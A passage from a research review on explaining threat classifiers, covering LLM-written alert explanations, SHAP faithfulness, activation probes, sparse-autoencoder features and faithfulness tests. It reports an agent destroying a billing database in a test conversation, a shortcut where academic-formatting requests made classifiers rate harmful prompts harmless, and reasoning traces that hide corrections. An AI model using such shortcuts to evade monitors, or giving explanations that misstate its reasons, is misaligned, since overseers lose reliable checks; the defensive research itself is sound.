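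Even the accuracy figures may be too high. Houssel and colleagues print GPT-4's explanation of the port 80 record as an example of the improvement. The explanation cites the 71-minute duration as a possible sign of unauthorised access, but that duration is almost certainly a recording error. Two other fields in the record give durations of 47 milliseconds, and the stated throughput of 200,000 bits per second roughly fits 1,247 bytes sent in that time. Over 71 minutes, the same bytes would come to about two bits per second. The long duration is also exactly 47 milliseconds short of the point at which a 32-bit microsecond counter returns to zero.

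A detector could still have learned to use this error as a shortcut if the error occurred mostly in the attack records of the training data. An explanation that cited the duration field would then be faithful, but its claim about a persistent connection would be false.

### Adding attributions to the prompt

*CyTReX* (Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu, 2026) gives the model that writes the explanation much more information about the detector. The system monitors control traffic for solar panels, batteries and similar equipment on a power grid. One model flags unusual traffic, and a classifier then names the attack. Llama 3.1 8B, which writes the explanation, receives both models' outputs, SHAP values, simple rules that imitate the classifier, and descriptions of related attacks from public databases. It returns a ranked list of hypotheses with evidence for each.

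Before the writer starts, a program checks whether two explanations of the classifier, the SHAP values and the rules, point to the same features. It then multiplies the classifier's confidence by 0.5 + 0.5V, where V is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the two agree. A confidence of 0.96 with V = 0.5 becomes 0.72. The check does not cover the writer's text.

Popoola and colleagues don't report a score for how well the text matches the SHAP values. They do report the writer's top hypothesis for six known attacks, with different amounts of information:

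| Actual attack | Classifier's label | Label, SHAP and rules | All of these and threat intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold restart | Cold restart | Cold restart | Denial of service |
| Warm restart | Warm restart | Cold restart | Denial of service |
| Disable unsolicited messages | Disable unsolicited messages | Cold restart | Replay |
| Initialise data | Rogue master | Cold restart | Replay |
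| Replay | Replay | Replay | Replay |
| Stop application | Device restart | Cold restart | Command injection |

The classifier was 99.58% accurate in testing, so the correct label was probably in the prompt nearly every time. The writer kept that label in four of six cases when it had no attributions, in two when it received SHAP values and rules, and in one when it received everything. Popoola and colleagues argue that "denial of service" fairly describes what a forced restart does, and that the full version gives up exact labels for richer context. That argument applies to the restarts and the stopped application, but not to the two attacks that the writer mislabelled as replays. Each cell has only one answer, so chance may explain some of the differences.

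The full version also ranked "replay" first for two kinds of reconnaissance that were not in the classifier's training data. A classifier trained on only six attacks has to give any new attack one of its existing labels, and the second model then finds evidence for the wrong label.

Attributions didn't help much with malicious scripts either. In *Detection and Explanation of PowerShell Malware with Large Language Models*, Wang, Topolovec and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 396 scripts in PowerShell, a language for administering Windows computers. Each model classified each script, marked the malicious lines and explained them. In one version, the model received only the script, so its account was a self-explanation. In the other, it also received the 30 most important features according to SHAP. These features came from a different detector and described sequences of events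 in Windows logs.

The researchers removed the marked lines and submitted what remained to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through more than 70 security products. On average, 40.3% of the products had flagged the original malicious scripts. Removing the lines lowered this average by 23.3 to 27.6 percentage points, depending on the model, when the models were given only the script, and by 23.0 to 25.9 points when they were also given SHAP values. Four of the five models did worse with SHAP. The researchers suspect that features from event logs distracted the models from analyzing the code. GPT-OSS's performance worsened the most, possibly also because it marked only 19.9% of the lines with SHAP, compared with 29.4% without.

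This test measures whether other products classify the marked lines as malicious, which concerns accuracy rather than faithfulness. The study doesn't compare the results with those from removing random lines, so part of the drop may have occurred because some products no longer recognised an altered file.

### Whether the prose matches the attributions

Wang and colleagues also compared the models' explanations with VirusTotal's descriptions of the same scripts. The scores on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, ranged from 82.5% to 84.5%. SHAP raised the score for three models, including GPT-OSS, even though the lines it marked had become less useful. The researchers acknowledge that BERTScore doesn't fully capture whether an explanation is factually correct.

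*HiFi-XAI* (Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues, 2026) also evaluates explanations by their similarity to reference texts. To generate the explanations, the researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small model, on 10,000 automatically generated descriptions of attacks. Each description contained the attack's name, its purpose, a sentence on technique and a list of the features with the highest attributions. The researchers wrote reference explanations for 100 such descriptions and compared Gemma's text with them. Gemma's text scored 0.99 on BERTScore and 0.91 on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

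A text can get such a score and still reverse an attribution. For example, changing "raised" to "lowered" in "The long duration of the connection raised the probability of an attack" leaves 11 of 12 words in place, for a ROUGE-L score of 0.92. The two explanations printed in the paper also don't mention any measured values. One describes a slow, covert theft of data but cites nothing in the traffic that points to it, so an analyst couldn't compare it with the attributions.

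*How good is my story?* (2024), a paper from outside security, describes a more direct test. A language model reads the explanation and extracts each feature's rank, its value, and whether it raised or lowered the score. A program then compares this list with the SHAP table. The method wrongly rejected only one of 53 correct explanations written by people.

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, applied a similar test to 100 explanations of predictions about exams, credit, health and football. In the worst of four runs by DeepSeek V3, 31 of the explanations contradicted the SHAP table. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the texts twice using a list of the errors, the number fell from 30 to 3 (the starting count varied slightly because the extraction isn't perfectly repeatable). In versions of the system that also used another critic to make the prose smoother,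 25 or more remained faulty. That critic's suggestions sometimes included reversing a feature's stated influence to fit common sense.

The errors tend to turn evidence against a decision into evidence for it, which matters for security alerts. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five models explain unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the direction of a feature's influence correctly 98.6% of the time, compared with 76.2% for Ministral 14B and 71.2% for GPT-4o mini. In 86% of the errors, the model presented something that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them, which the paper calls a plausible falsehood. When all the main features were favourable, some models invented a reason, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges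 in the past".

A second model that must explain why traffic is malicious is likewise prone to presenting reassuring evidence as suspicious, as with port 80. None of the security studies above measured how often this happens. CyTReX and HiFi-XAI both use models smaller than Ministral 14B, so the problem may be common in their explanations.

### Faithful to the wrong attributions

Even a perfect retelling is only as faithful as the attributions behind it. He and Martens state that tests like theirs assume the attributions correctly describe the model, which is often doubtful. *Evaluating explainable AI* tested four attribution methods on an LSTM that sorted real alerts from a university's security centre. The researchers set random groups of features to neutral values and checked whether the model's output changed as much as the attributions predicted. The average correlation was 0.76 for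 DeepLIFT, 0.42 for LIME, 0.40 for SHAP and 0.18 for integrated gradients. A second model given the integrated gradients attributions could report every number correctly and still describe the detector poorly.

Better estimates would not remove the problem entirely. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can give weight to features that are irrelevant to a prediction, meaning that they belong to no minimal set of features that guarantees the verdict. Suppose a detector flags a connection if it uses an unusual port or lasts a long time, and all four combinations of port and duration are equally common. A short connection on an unusual port scores 1, against an average of 0.75. The port alone guarantees the verdict, so the duration is irrelevant, yet the Shapley values are +0.375 for the port and −0.125 for the duration.

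A writer would correctly report that the short duration counted as evidence against an attack. An analyst might then conclude that a longer connection would have raised the detector's score, when the score would have been the same. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can even get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

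Awasthi and colleagues designed HiFi-XAI to address this weakness, warning that unfaithful attributions lead to "a well-written but misleading narrative". Their method fills in missing features using records similar to the one in the alert, which should produce fewer impossible combinations. On one dataset, the share of attacks caught by an XGBoost detector fell by 59 percentage points when the 30 highest-ranked of 46 features were removed. In their reconstruction of an earlier system that used SHAP, the drop was 1.6 points. This supports the method's general ranking of features, but the experiment didn't test the attributions for individual alerts or the text that Gemma wrote from them.

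### What structured evidence makes checkable

One clear advantage of including attributions in the prompt is that a program can check the explanation against them. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding bank accounts used to launder money, where explanations may cite only the ten features with the largest SHAP values out of 280. A program could reject any explanation that cites another feature. Without attributions, as in eX-NIDS, it could confirm that a quoted value appears in the record, but not that the value mattered to the detector. An ordinary program also suits this job better than an LLM judge, since judges are weaker at verifying numbers, according to research cited in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026).

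For the port 80 alert, such a program would flag the claim that the port made the traffic suspicious, because the port's SHAP value is negative. It would accept the duration of 71 minutes because that matches the record, even though the record is probably wrong. It also couldn't reject the claim that an attacker was maintaining access, because SHAP values describe a detector's score and not anyone's intentions. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions investigators that these values can't prove malicious intent on their own. To confirm the claim about the attacker, an analyst would have to go back to the traffic.

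## Reading the classifier's internal activations

Someone who has the classifier's weights can inspect its activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of relying on a second model's account. Llama 3.1 8B represents every token as 4,096 numbers in each layer, and no single number has a meaning a person could look up. Researchers mostly interpret these activations with linear probes or sparse autoencoders.

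### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on another model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability with a function called the sigmoid:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b and leaves the larger model unchanged.

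*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trains probes on XSTest, 450 prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share alarming words. One pair is "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Suppose the layer had only three activations, and the probe multiplied them by weights of 1, 0.5 and 2 and added a constant of −2. If the question about a person produces the activations 0.8, −0.2 and 1.5, the sum is 0.8 − 0.1 + 3.0 − 2 = 1.7, and the probability of harm is 0.85. If the question about Python produces 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the sum is −0.5 and the probability is 0.38.

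A developer can attach a probe to a phishing classifier to find out whether the classifier's activations contain certain information, such as the presence of an unfamiliar link. A probe attached to a chatbot can also serve as the threat classifier itself. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes one built at Reflection AI. It has about 350,000 parameters and uses a small network to carry information from token to token before computing the weighted sum. The researchers set it to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. It then caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in new conversations with AI agents, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. In one synthetic conversation, a user described destroying a billing database as routine "offboarding". The probe flagged both the request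 and the agent's commands, while Kimi K3 flagged neither.

Such a probe shows an analyst where the harm occurs but gives no reason for its score. The location can also be misleading because each score depends on all the earlier tokens. The score may cross the threshold at one word mainly because of another word several sentences earlier.

A probe can be accurate because it has learned a shortcut. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets they were trained on. They then had GPT-4o turn harmful prompts into harmless ones of the same form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions more freely, the probes flagged 17% or less. They had apparently learned the phrasing common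 in harmful-prompt datasets.

XSTest makes that shortcut harder to use. Tsatsos measured AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The probes reached 0.88 to 0.93 on types of prompt they had not seen in training, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. Their lead shrank on prompts from another dataset, OR-Bench, where they reached 0.67 to 0.84 and the text-only classifier reached 0.64. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. They therefore captured more than vocabulary, but still responded partly to how harmful a prompt sounded.

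### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what its training labels define. A sparse autoencoder learns without labels, by rewriting the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × Σ |f_i|

The first line turns the activations h into a much longer list of feature values f, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The second line rebuilds the activations from the features. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on feature values. The penalty leaves most features at zero for any one token. Each feature i has a direction d_i, the list of numbers it adds to the rebuilt activations per unit of its value.

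The question "How can I kill a person?" again has activations of 0.8, −0.2 and 1.5. Suppose two features are active: "killing", with value 0.8 and direction (1, 0, 0), and "harm to a person", with value 1.4 and direction (0, −0.2, 1). If b_dec is zero, the reconstructed activations are 0.8, −0.28 and 1.4, which are close to the originals. For the Python question, we would expect "killing" to be active again and "harm to a person" to stay at zero. We learn much more from these features than from a probability of 0.38.

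A person or a language model labels each feature later, by reading the texts on which the feature is most active and writing a short description. These labels are guesses. A common check is to give a language model the label and some new texts and ask it to estimate how active the feature will be on each.

### Present, used and correctly named

Suppose a feature labelled "unfamiliar link" is active when the phishing classifier flags the password email. The explanation "flagged because of the link" then makes three separate claims:

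| Claim | Test | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain information about the link | Train a probe to detect such links and try it on new emails | The classifier may ignore the information |
| The classifier uses this feature | Remove the feature and see whether the verdict changes | The feature may respond to something other than links |
| The label is right | Try emails that have the link but not the footer, and the reverse | The classifier may ignore a correctly labelled feature |

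If the footer alone drives the verdict, a probe could still detect links almost perfectly, because the network processes every word of the email.

To ablate a feature, the researcher subtracts its contribution from the activations, h − f_i × d_i, and lets the network continue from there. If the probability of phishing drops, the classifier was using the feature for this email. If nothing changes, the classifier may still have used it, because another feature can carry the same information. Steering instead adds a multiple of the feature's direction, h + α × d_i. It shows that the direction can change the verdict, which is weaker evidence that the classifier used the feature for this email, and a large α can produce activations that no real email would. The experiment that swapped LR-Guard's internal vectors between prompts also tested what the classifier uses, but for whole vectors rather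 than single features.

Ablation and steering are weak tests of whether a feature's label is correct. If the link and the footer always appeared together in the texts someone used to name the feature, "unfamiliar link" might be a footer feature, and ablating it would have the same effect under either name. However, an intervention can cast doubt on a label, for example if increasing "harm to a person" made a guardrail report a copyright violation.

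In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how far the features a probe reads can differ from those the model uses. Their probe detects whether a statement is true, not whether it is a threat, but the method would also apply to threat classifiers. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions incorrectly, then ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder both by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's answer was to the feature. The top 100 of each ranking had only 12 features in common. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both measures changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and ablating 54 changed it for 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and ablating random features changed 1%.

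This is partly because a feature can match the probe's weights perfectly and still contribute nothing if its value is zero on the prompts in question. Ablating the 16 features that best matched the weights changed 6.1% of answers. When the researchers also considered the features' values in choosing which 16 to ablate, 17.6% of answers changed.

For harmful prompts, *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) defines a feature's "safety criticality" as the share of prompts refused while the feature is active that the chatbot answers once the feature is ablated. The paper treats any value above zero as causal validation. This is a low bar, because a feature that mattered to only 1 refusal in 200 would pass, even though it would not help an analyst explain any of the other 199.

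The features' written descriptions have been tested less than their effects. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used features to defend chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. The researchers ignored the descriptions when choosing which features to use, because current methods for writing them are limited. When they later read the descriptions of the top 25 features, they concluded that using single features to explain behaviour "remains quite challenging".

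### Do named features detect threats as well?

An explanation based on features is more attractive if a classifier built on them works about as well as a probe on raw activations. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a 2024 Anthropic study by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, compared the two on prompts about biological weapons. Features did slightly better on some synthetic data, while raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. On prompts translated into other languages or encoded, features reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations.

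The features also revealed a shortcut. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" was active on requests for academic formatting, such as a word limit or italic headings. The researchers added three such requests, one at a time, to each of 300 harmful prompts, and both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 results harmless. Polite phrases, which the researchers had picked by inspecting the raw activations, were far less effective. The experiment tested both the feature and its label, since someone who relied on the label could predict which new sentences would fool the classifier.

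A small decision tree built on the features was even easier to read. In simplified form, it checked whether a prompt mentioned dangerous pathogens, turning something into an aerosol, or keeping a pathogen viable. Such trees were less accurate than the weighted sums at detecting harmful prompts.

Google DeepMind's 2025 results were much less favourable. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent, using harmful and ordinary prompts, some with jailbreaks added. They also included harmless requests that quote harmful text, such as asking how many words it contains. A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 when tested on other datasets and jailbreaks. The best single feature could not fit even the training data well. Around 20 features together fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the probe on the test data.

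The team had expected the opposite, reasoning that a classifier limited to a few meaningful features would have less room for shortcuts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. The rebuilt activations also lacked some of the information, since a probe trained on them scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new data than one trained on the originals. This and similar findings elsewhere led the team to scale back its work on sparse autoencoders.

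The DeepMind team's linear probe did well, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes caught only 0% to 31% of the prompts in one unfamiliar harmful set. Data cleaning may partly explain the difference. The DeepMind team cleaned its data first, after an autoencoder feature for question marks revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The measures also differ. AUC depends only on how the scores rank prompts, whereas catching a prompt requires a threshold. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, and it caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, still lists new kinds of data as a difficult problem for both probes and language-model classifiers.

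The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the DeepMind comparison tested the wrong thing, because even a perfect autoencoder might not yield classifiers that generalise better, and a probe used only for its classifications doesn't interpret anything. He thought it would be fairer to let people use the features' labels to exclude those they consider irrelevant. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that the size of the gap suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. The interpretability company Goodfire has argued that tests on familiar, cleanly labelled data may understate the value of features. The encoded prompts in Anthropic's experiment are one example that supports this.

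Steering has produced a similar dispute. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods steered models better than sparse autoencoders did, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that autoencoders can outperform simple methods.

The strongest recent result in favour of features as detectors comes from Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*. They applied a sparse autoencoder to the guardrail Qwen3Guard and scored each feature j by how well it separates unsafe from safe examples:

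s_j = (mean on unsafe − mean on safe) / (standard deviation on unsafe + standard deviation on safe)

A feature that averages 3.0 on unsafe text and 0.5 on safe text, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.25, gets a score of 2. The system keeps the 32 or so highest-scoring features, multiplies each one's value at the current token by its score, adds up the results and stops the chatbot if the total exceeds a threshold. The system's average F1 was 90.8 on prompts and 84.3 on responses, compared with 84.4 and 77.7 for the guardrail's own written verdicts. The main comparison doesn't include a linear probe trained on the same examples, so it doesn't overturn the DeepMind result.

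NExT-Guard's success also shows why its features can't simply be used to explain Qwen3Guard's verdicts. Two systems with such different F1 scores must disagree on many inputs, and on those inputs the features support the verdict that Qwen3Guard didn't give. The method even reached F1 scores of 80 to 85 on Qwen3 8B, a general model not trained as a guardrail, so that model contained information about harm even though it gave no safety verdict to explain.

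### GAVEL's readable rules

Labelling features after training is uncertain, so Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, start with the labels. They define 23 "cognitive elements", such as "creating content", "making a threat" and "personal information", and train a detector to find each one in a chatbot's activations. Logical rules then combine the elements. The formula for phishing is

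create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

To train the detector, the researchers collect about 300 short texts for each element. They ask the chatbot to revise each text while thinking about the element, and record the outputs of its attention layers as it writes. A small recurrent network learns to recognise the elements from these recordings. During a real conversation, the network gives every token a probability for each element. A rule fires when its required combination of elements has appeared within a window, which in the experiments was the whole conversation. An operator can change a rule without retraining anything.

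For the evaluation, GPT-4.1 wrote conversations in nine categories of misuse, each with harmless conversations on closely related topics. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations passed:

| Method (chatbot: Mistral 7B) | Balanced accuracy, phishing | False alarms, phishing | Balanced accuracy, all nine | False alarms, all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
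| GAVEL | 0.97 | 0% | 0.96 | 0% |
| Activation classifier trained on the misuse categories | 0.82 | 35% | 0.92 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4, which reads the text | 0.99 | 0% | 0.93 | 3% |

GAVEL had the best average, though Llama Guard 4 did slightly better on phishing. GPT-4 matched GAVEL on plain conversations when the researchers told it what to look for. When they diluted the harmful content with harmless chat, GPT-4 caught only 12% of the conversations that encouraged delusions, while GAVEL caught more than 85% in every category. GAVEL was trained on English texts, but it also caught 95% of phishing conversations in Spanish and 86% in Mandarin.

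These results contradict the idea that readable classifiers must detect less. But GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, which may have made the elements easier to recognise. GAVEL raised false alarms in 8.8% of cases on UltraChat, a collection of everyday conversations with chatbots. The phishing rule could cause some of these, because a request to write a CV with a phone number involves both creating content and personal information. In July 2026, when the researchers were due to present GAVEL at the Black Hat security conference, SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) still described it as a research project.

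When a rule fires, an analyst can see which elements the detectors found and at which words. This explanation is faithful to the alert's logic because the rule triggered the alert. But the detector behind each element is an ordinary neural network. The one for "making a threat" might respond to an angry tone, or to traces of the instruction to think about threats. The accuracy figures also measure only how well the detectors identify which elements are present. They don't show that the chatbot would stop writing the phishing message if someone removed "creating content" from its activations.

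The names can be wrong even in the written rules. The plain-language version of the phishing rule uses "grant", but the formula uses a different element, "provide or give". An auditor who read only the plain version would be mistaken about when the rule fires.

### Choosing a probe, features or both

An operator who mainly wants to block harmful prompts has good reason to choose a probe, which takes little compute and doesn't need named features. A weaker classifier with named features can be more useful to a developer looking for shortcuts, because the names give the developer ideas for experiments, as the academic formatting did. That advantage may be smaller than it looks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods without autoencoders find spurious correlations about as well. Smith and colleagues note that one such method is to read the texts a linear probe scores highest.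 Names would most help an analyst or auditor who needs the reason for one verdict, but this user also has the least opportunity to check them.

It is also possible to keep the probe for the verdict and use the features to explain its score. Because the probe's score is a weighted sum, it splits exactly. Leaving out constants,

w · h = Σ f_i × (w · d_i) + w · (h − ĥ)

For "How can I kill a person?", the "killing" feature contributes 0.80 to the probe's total of 3.70, and "harm to a person" contributes 2.66. The remaining 0.24 comes from the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, and should be reported as unexplained. If the probe is the threat classifier, this breakdown describes what produced its score, though the features' names still need testing. If a guardrail writes its own verdict and the probe only runs alongside it, the breakdown explains the probe. Tiwari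 and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect the guardrail to rely on the same features.

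## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Anyone can check the breakdown of a probe's score by adding up its parts, but most explanations of threat classifiers can't be checked this way, because there is no record of the true reasons for a classifier's decision to compare them with.

Designers can sometimes build a system that records part of how it reached a result. In *MARS* (2026), a system for analyzing malware, a language model makes claims about a program, each with a category and a severity. A fixed rule outside the model then computes the score from the categories and severities. Anyone who keeps the claims can repeat the calculation, so the claims are a faithful explanation of the score. They don't explain why the model made them, and another run may produce different claims.

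In other cases, researchers check for something that should be true if the explanation is faithful. For example, removing the words the explanation cites should make the classifier less confident. Failing such a test counts against an explanation, but passing doesn't prove that it is faithful.

### Deleting the cited words

A deletion test has two standard measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the classifier's confidence falls when the researcher removes the cited parts E from the input x. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the researcher removes everything else:

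comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without E)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(E alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a low value for sufficiency. Suppose an explanation of the example email cites the password request and the link. Removing both leaves only the word "today" and lowers the probability of phishing from 0.95 to 0.10, so comprehensiveness is 0.85. Keeping only those two parts gives a probability of 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.05. An explanation that cites only the link has a fairly high comprehensiveness of 0.50. But the link by itself gives a probability of only 0.40, so sufficiency is 0.55, which shows that the explanation leaves out something important.

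The test also catches the misleading explanation from the footer example, since deleting the cited link changes nothing.

Researchers often delete the cited parts one after another and average the drops. The result is called AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve":

AOPC = (1/K) × Σ_k comprehensiveness after deletion step k

Deleting the link, then the password request, then "today" gives drops of 0.50, 0.85 and 0.90, for an AOPC of 0.75. Deleting the same parts in a random order gives 0.64 on average, because any order eventually removes the important parts. A score of 0.75 is therefore hard to interpret without the random score for comparison.

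Islam and colleagues ran this test on the evidence spans that ARBITER, the guardrail that argues both sides, quotes from unsafe prompts. They deleted the first span, the first two, the first three and then all of them, running the guardrail again each time. Its average confidence that the original prompts were unsafe was 0.99. They trained and tested it on three datasets in nine combinations, and the AOPC ranged from 0.296 to 0.699, with an average of 0.531. These are the two extremes and one result in which the training and test data came from the same source:

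| Training data | Test data | Confidence after deleting the first span | After deleting all spans | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | AEGIS 2.0 | 0.469 | 0.221 | 0.699 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | AEGIS 2.0 | 0.542 | 0.192 | 0.690 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.877 | 0.561 | 0.296 |

On WildGuardMix, ARBITER's confidence still averaged 0.561 after all the quoted evidence was deleted, so it often had grounds for its verdict that it had not quoted. The paper doesn't report results for deleting random spans, so we can't tell how much of the average drop of 0.531 would have occurred whatever text was deleted. It doesn't report sufficiency either.

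Islam and Surdeanu tested LEG, the guardrail that marks words, by masking the one, two or three words it had most confidently marked as unsafe. When they masked three words, the F1 score of the largest version fell from 87.8 to 37.8 on AEGIS 2.0, but only from 88.0 to 77.7 on WildGuardMix. They didn't mask random words for comparison.

One objection to deletion tests is that they produce text unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Without the words cited in the explanation, "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data" becomes "Tell me how to into an account and". The classifier's confidence might drop because the sentence is broken, rather than because those particular words are missing. Deleting the same number of random words would help to separate the two effects, since it also breaks the sentence. The problem is harder to fix in sufficiency tests, which keep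 only the cited words, because "hack steal personal data" is hardly a sentence. Replacing the cited words with harmless ones that fit the grammar avoids broken text, but the result then depends on the choice of replacements.

Such a test is also especially weak for threat classifiers, because deleting the harmful words from a prompt often makes it harmless, and a good classifier should then change its verdict. When someone masks "bomb" in "How to make a bomb" and LEG calls the rest safe, the answer is reasonable, but the F1 score counts it as an error. Almost any list of dangerous words would pass the test, even one written by someone who had never seen the classifier.

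The drop does show that the words affected the verdict, and whether an explanation is faithful doesn't depend on where it came from. But this also means the test can't distinguish a description of this particular classifier from general knowledge about what makes prompts harmful.

Testing false alarms would help here. "How to kill a computer process?" is harmless with or without the word "kill". If a guardrail flags the question, cites "kill" and stops flagging it once the word is gone, the change can't be due to removing real harm. Islam and colleagues tested only unsafe prompts that ARBITER had correctly flagged, so their results don't include such cases.

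### Comparing what drove the verdict with what drove the explanation

A paragraph of reasons often paraphrases the input, which leaves no exact words to delete. For such explanations, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, developed CC-SHAP, which compares how much each input token contributed to the verdict with how much it contributed to the text of the explanation. The program first computes Shapley values φ for the verdict and scales them so that their absolute values add up to 1:

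r_j = φ_j / Σ_i |φ_i|

It then does the same for every token of the explanation and averages the results. This gives two lists of contributions, C_P for the prediction and C_E for the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity between them:

CC-SHAP = (C_P · C_E) / (|C_P| × |C_E|)

Lists with the same proportions score 1, unrelated lists score 0 and opposite lists score −1. Suppose the footer supplies 0.9 of the contributions to a phishing verdict and the link supplies 0.1, but the footer supplies 0.1 of the contributions to the explanation and the link supplies 0.9. The score is then 0.18 / 0.82 = 0.22.

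*Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* applied this measure to 20 phishing and 20 legitimate emails:

| Model | CC-SHAP, phishing | CC-SHAP, legitimate | Accuracy, phishing | Accuracy, legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 40% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 30% | 100% |
| Wizard-7B | 0.12 | 0.19 | 80% | 95% |

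The researchers describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and consistency. Three models are too few to establish one, and 40% of 20 emails is only eight. The results do illustrate that a high score doesn't indicate a correct verdict. Llama-2-7B scored 0.99 on a phishing email posing as a Chase Bank survey, even though it called the email legitimate. One reason it gave was that the sender's name matched the company in the subject line. The researchers also measured these scores before training the models to detect phishing, so the scores don't describe the trained classifiers.

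Scores this high are suspicious because Parcalabescu and Frank measured between −0.16 and 0.09 for Llama-2-7B on other tasks, and their detailed results for 11 models on three tasks include nothing above 0.35. The difference between emails and those tasks may explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that the implementation matters too. The phishing researchers masked words by replacing them with a padding token, a filler normally used to make texts equally long. If this disrupts everything the model writes in much the same way, the two lists will be similar regardless of why the model reached its verdict.

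Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and the earlier tests they reviewed measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's answers and explanations fit together, rather than faithfulness. An explanation must be consistent with the verdict to be faithful, but consistency isn't enough. A model trained to produce both answers and explanations might use a different internal process for each, and the two processes could have nothing in common except the words they depend on. They still think CC-SHAP comes closer to the model's workings than tests that compare only the model's outputs.

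Another limit of CC-SHAP is that it measures which input words influenced the explanation but does not assess the explanation's content. If the footer led the classifier both to flag the email and to write a sentence about a suspicious link, the footer would dominate both lists and the score would be high, even though the explanation gave the reader the wrong reason.

### Tampering with the reasoning trace

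When a model reasons before it answers, researchers can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes tests from 2023 in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let the model continue. If the answer stayed the same, the reasoning had apparently not affected it. Scores ranged from less than 10% to more than 60%, depending on the task.

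A model's written reasoning can leave out corrections. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trace in which a model wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. A reader who kept using 16 would get a different answer from the model's.

Parcalabescu and Frank object that these tests assume the model needs its trace. If it can answer just as well from the question alone, it can ignore an inserted mistake, and the test reveals little about whether the original trace reflected how the model reached its answer. This may be true of threat classifiers, since guardrails that write no reasoning often classify about as well as those that do. The survey also describes a method from Tutek and colleagues that changes the model instead of the text. They made a model unlearn the content of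 one reasoning step, then checked whether its answer changed. This addresses the worry that a model can reconstruct a deleted step from what it learned in training.

None of these experiments would reveal that a footer had led the classifier to write a persuasive trace about a link. To find such a hidden cause, researchers have to control part of the input.

### Inserting a hint

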